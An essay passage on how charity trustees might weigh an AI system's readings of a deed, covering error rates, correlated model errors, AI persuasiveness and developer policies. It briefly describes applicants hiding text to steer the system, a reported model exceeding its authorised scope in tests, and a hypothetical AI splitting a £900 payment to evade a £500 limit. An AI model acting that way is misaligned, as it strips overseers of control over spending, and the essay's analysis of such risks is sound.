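The trustees could give the system's readings of the deed any of four kinds of authority.

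| Grant | If the treasurer disagrees with a reading | If the system gives no argument |
|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | He follows it on every question about the deed | It still settles the matter |
| Replacement within a tested domain | He follows it on the kinds of question the trustees have tested, and decides the rest himself | It still settles the tested questions |
| Source-based weight | He becomes less sure and may overrule it | It still counts |
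| Reasons only | He follows it only if its argument changes his mind | It counts for nothing |

**Full replacement** makes most sense when people need an answer more than they need the best one, which was Alexander and Schauer's reason for wanting a final interpreter of the constitution. The system answers at once and has no relatives who could profit from the decision. But its answers have to stay settled. If one trustee can get the opposite answer by rephrasing the question, they will all argue about how to phrase it. To prevent this, the trustees would have to agree on the wording in advance or forbid anyone to ask a second time.

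They would also be trusting whoever maintains the system. A new version may interpret "equipment" differently, and every charity using the system would then change its practice on the same day, whereas a lawyer who changes her mind affects only her own clients.

**Replacement within a tested domain** keeps much of the speed and adds evidence of accuracy. The trustees could collect 200 past questions about the deed whose answers they accept, and compare the system's answers with them. If it gets 190 right, its true error rate on such questions is probably between about 3 and 9 per cent. But it may still be much less accurate in one area. If 20 of the questions were about software and the system got 5 of those wrong, along with 5 of the other 180, its error rate was 25 per cent on software and under 3 per cent on everything else. The trustees should then decide software questions themselves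 and let the system decide the rest.

The system's record may also stop being a good guide once schools know that an AI is reading their applications. They can learn which phrases lead to approval, and a dishonest applicant might hide text in a document to steer the system's answer. The trustees can reduce these risks by retesting the system on recent applications and after every new version.

Even within a tested domain, the charity has to decide which payments to check before making them. Suppose a check costs £15 of the treasurer's time, the system misreads the deed in 5 per cent of cases, and a check catches 80 per cent of its mistakes. A check then prevents a mistake 4 per cent of the time, so it is worth making only if a mistake would cost more than £375. If the charity can easily recover a wrong payment, a mistake costs less than the payment, and the treasurer can leave larger sums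 unchecked.

**Source-based weight** suits questions on which the treasurer knows something the system doesn't, or on which the system has only a general record. He can learn from the system's interpretation without being bound by it, and he can be more cautious when a mistake would be expensive. But he has to judge how much weight the interpretation deserves, and AI systems make it much easier to commit the familiar error of counting one source several times. He can ask ten copies of the same model in a minute, and if they all agree, he may feel that he has consulted ten experts.

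Suppose a model is right about deeds 90 per cent of the time, but half its errors come from misconceptions that every copy shares. If three copies give the same answer, it is about 94 per cent likely to be right, compared with 99.9 per cent if their errors were independent. A vote of a thousand copies would still be wrong on about 5 questions in 100, because voting can't remove the shared errors. Newsom's thirty answers from three models show how consistent each model is, but they are much weaker evidence than the opinions of thirty independent readers. For a useful second opinion, the treasurer should ask a person, or at least a model from another developer, though the two developers may have trained their models on much of the same text.

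**Reasons only** looks like the safest grant of authority. The treasurer acts on the AI's reading only if he understands the argument for it and agrees, so he can defend the payment himself. It therefore doesn't matter whether a machine can have authority or take responsibility. This grant also suits a principal with an unusual purpose, since he can reject an argument that assumes the wrong purpose.

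But this grant protects him only if sound arguments convince him more often than unsound ones. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These results suggest that a system may be convincing because it argues well, whatever the merits of its case, though they don't show that the systems persuade people of falsehoods as easily as of truths.

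Suppose the treasurer begins with no view, and a human lawyer's arguments convince him 70 per cent of the time when they are sound and 30 per cent of the time when they aren't. If she convinces him, he should be 70 per cent confident that she is right. Now suppose an AI system's arguments convince him 90 per cent of the time when they are sound and 80 per cent of the time when they aren't. Being convinced should then raise his confidence only from 50 to about 53 per cent, even though he will feel at least as sure as he did with the lawyer.

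He may also be deferring without realising it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) links showing a model's step-by-step reasoning with users' tendency to see the model as humanlike and intellectually superior, and so to defer to it. It contrasts this with clocks and calculators, which people don't usually regard as having expertise or judgement. A user who agrees after reading several pages of reasoning may have been swayed by its length rather than its content.

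The treasurer can protect himself by asking for the best argument on each side, ideally in separate conversations, and by checking every quotation against the deed. If both arguments convince him, he knows that finding an argument convincing is a poor guide on this question. He would then do better to rely on the system's tested accuracy, if someone has measured it, than on its arguments. This reverses the usual advice to trust an adviser's reasons more than her say-so.

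### What developers tell their models to do

Developers must choose among similar policies when deciding how a model should treat an ambiguous instruction. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to consider the goals and unstated standards behind them. If a business that uses Claude gives it conflicting instructions, one permissive and one cautious, Claude should generally follow the cautious one.

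Under the constitution, Claude should also look for ways to keep working on long tasks, where waiting for a person can waste a great deal of time. For instance, it can make choices that are clear and easy to reverse. But it should take special care before a destructive action, because that is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, take a similar position. A model should consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the burden of asking a question. For longer tasks, the Spec adds an agreed *scope of autonomy*, which covers what the model may do, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask.

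Under both documents, a model may act on a reasonable reading while the principal is silent, but that reading isn't final, and the model should accept a correction. For small, reversible decisions this is close to replacement, and for large ones it is close to advice. The £375 calculation supports roughly the same division. But the model itself usually has to judge whether an instruction is ambiguous, as judges did with statutes under *Chevron*, and whether an action is serious enough to ask about.

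Anthropic also asks Claude to interpret the constitution where it is unclear, by choosing the reading that makes the document the most coherent version of itself, taking into account Anthropic's explanations and broader intentions. This gives Claude considerable freedom, since people can disagree about what makes a document coherent. Anthropic limits that freedom by asking Claude not to undermine human oversight, and Anthropic can also rewrite the text, as Hoadly's legislators could.

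### Who interprets the limits

These documents describe how developers want their models to behave, and models don't always behave that way. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped its plan for an October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal safety tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

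A model can exceed its scope because it misunderstands the limits or because it understands and disregards them. Clearer instructions may fix a misunderstanding, but to restrain a model that disregards its limits, the principal needs barriers that don't depend on the model's cooperation, such as a bank account that rejects any payment above a set amount.

Misunderstandings are still a reason to treat limits differently from other instructions. Suppose the trustees let the system spend up to £500 per school on equipment without asking. A school wants a licence that costs £900, and the system takes the limit to apply to each payment, so it pays in two instalments of £450. By interpreting the limit, the system has also decided how much authority it has, even if its reading of "equipment" is excellent and the trustees were right to let that reading replace their own.

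An arbitrator who rules on his own jurisdiction does the same thing, and a court can usually review his ruling. Whichever grant they choose, the trustees can get similar protection by requiring the system to ask when it is unclear whether an action falls within its limits. If 3 payments in 100 raise such a doubt and each question takes the treasurer ten minutes, he spends half an hour on questions for every hundred payments.
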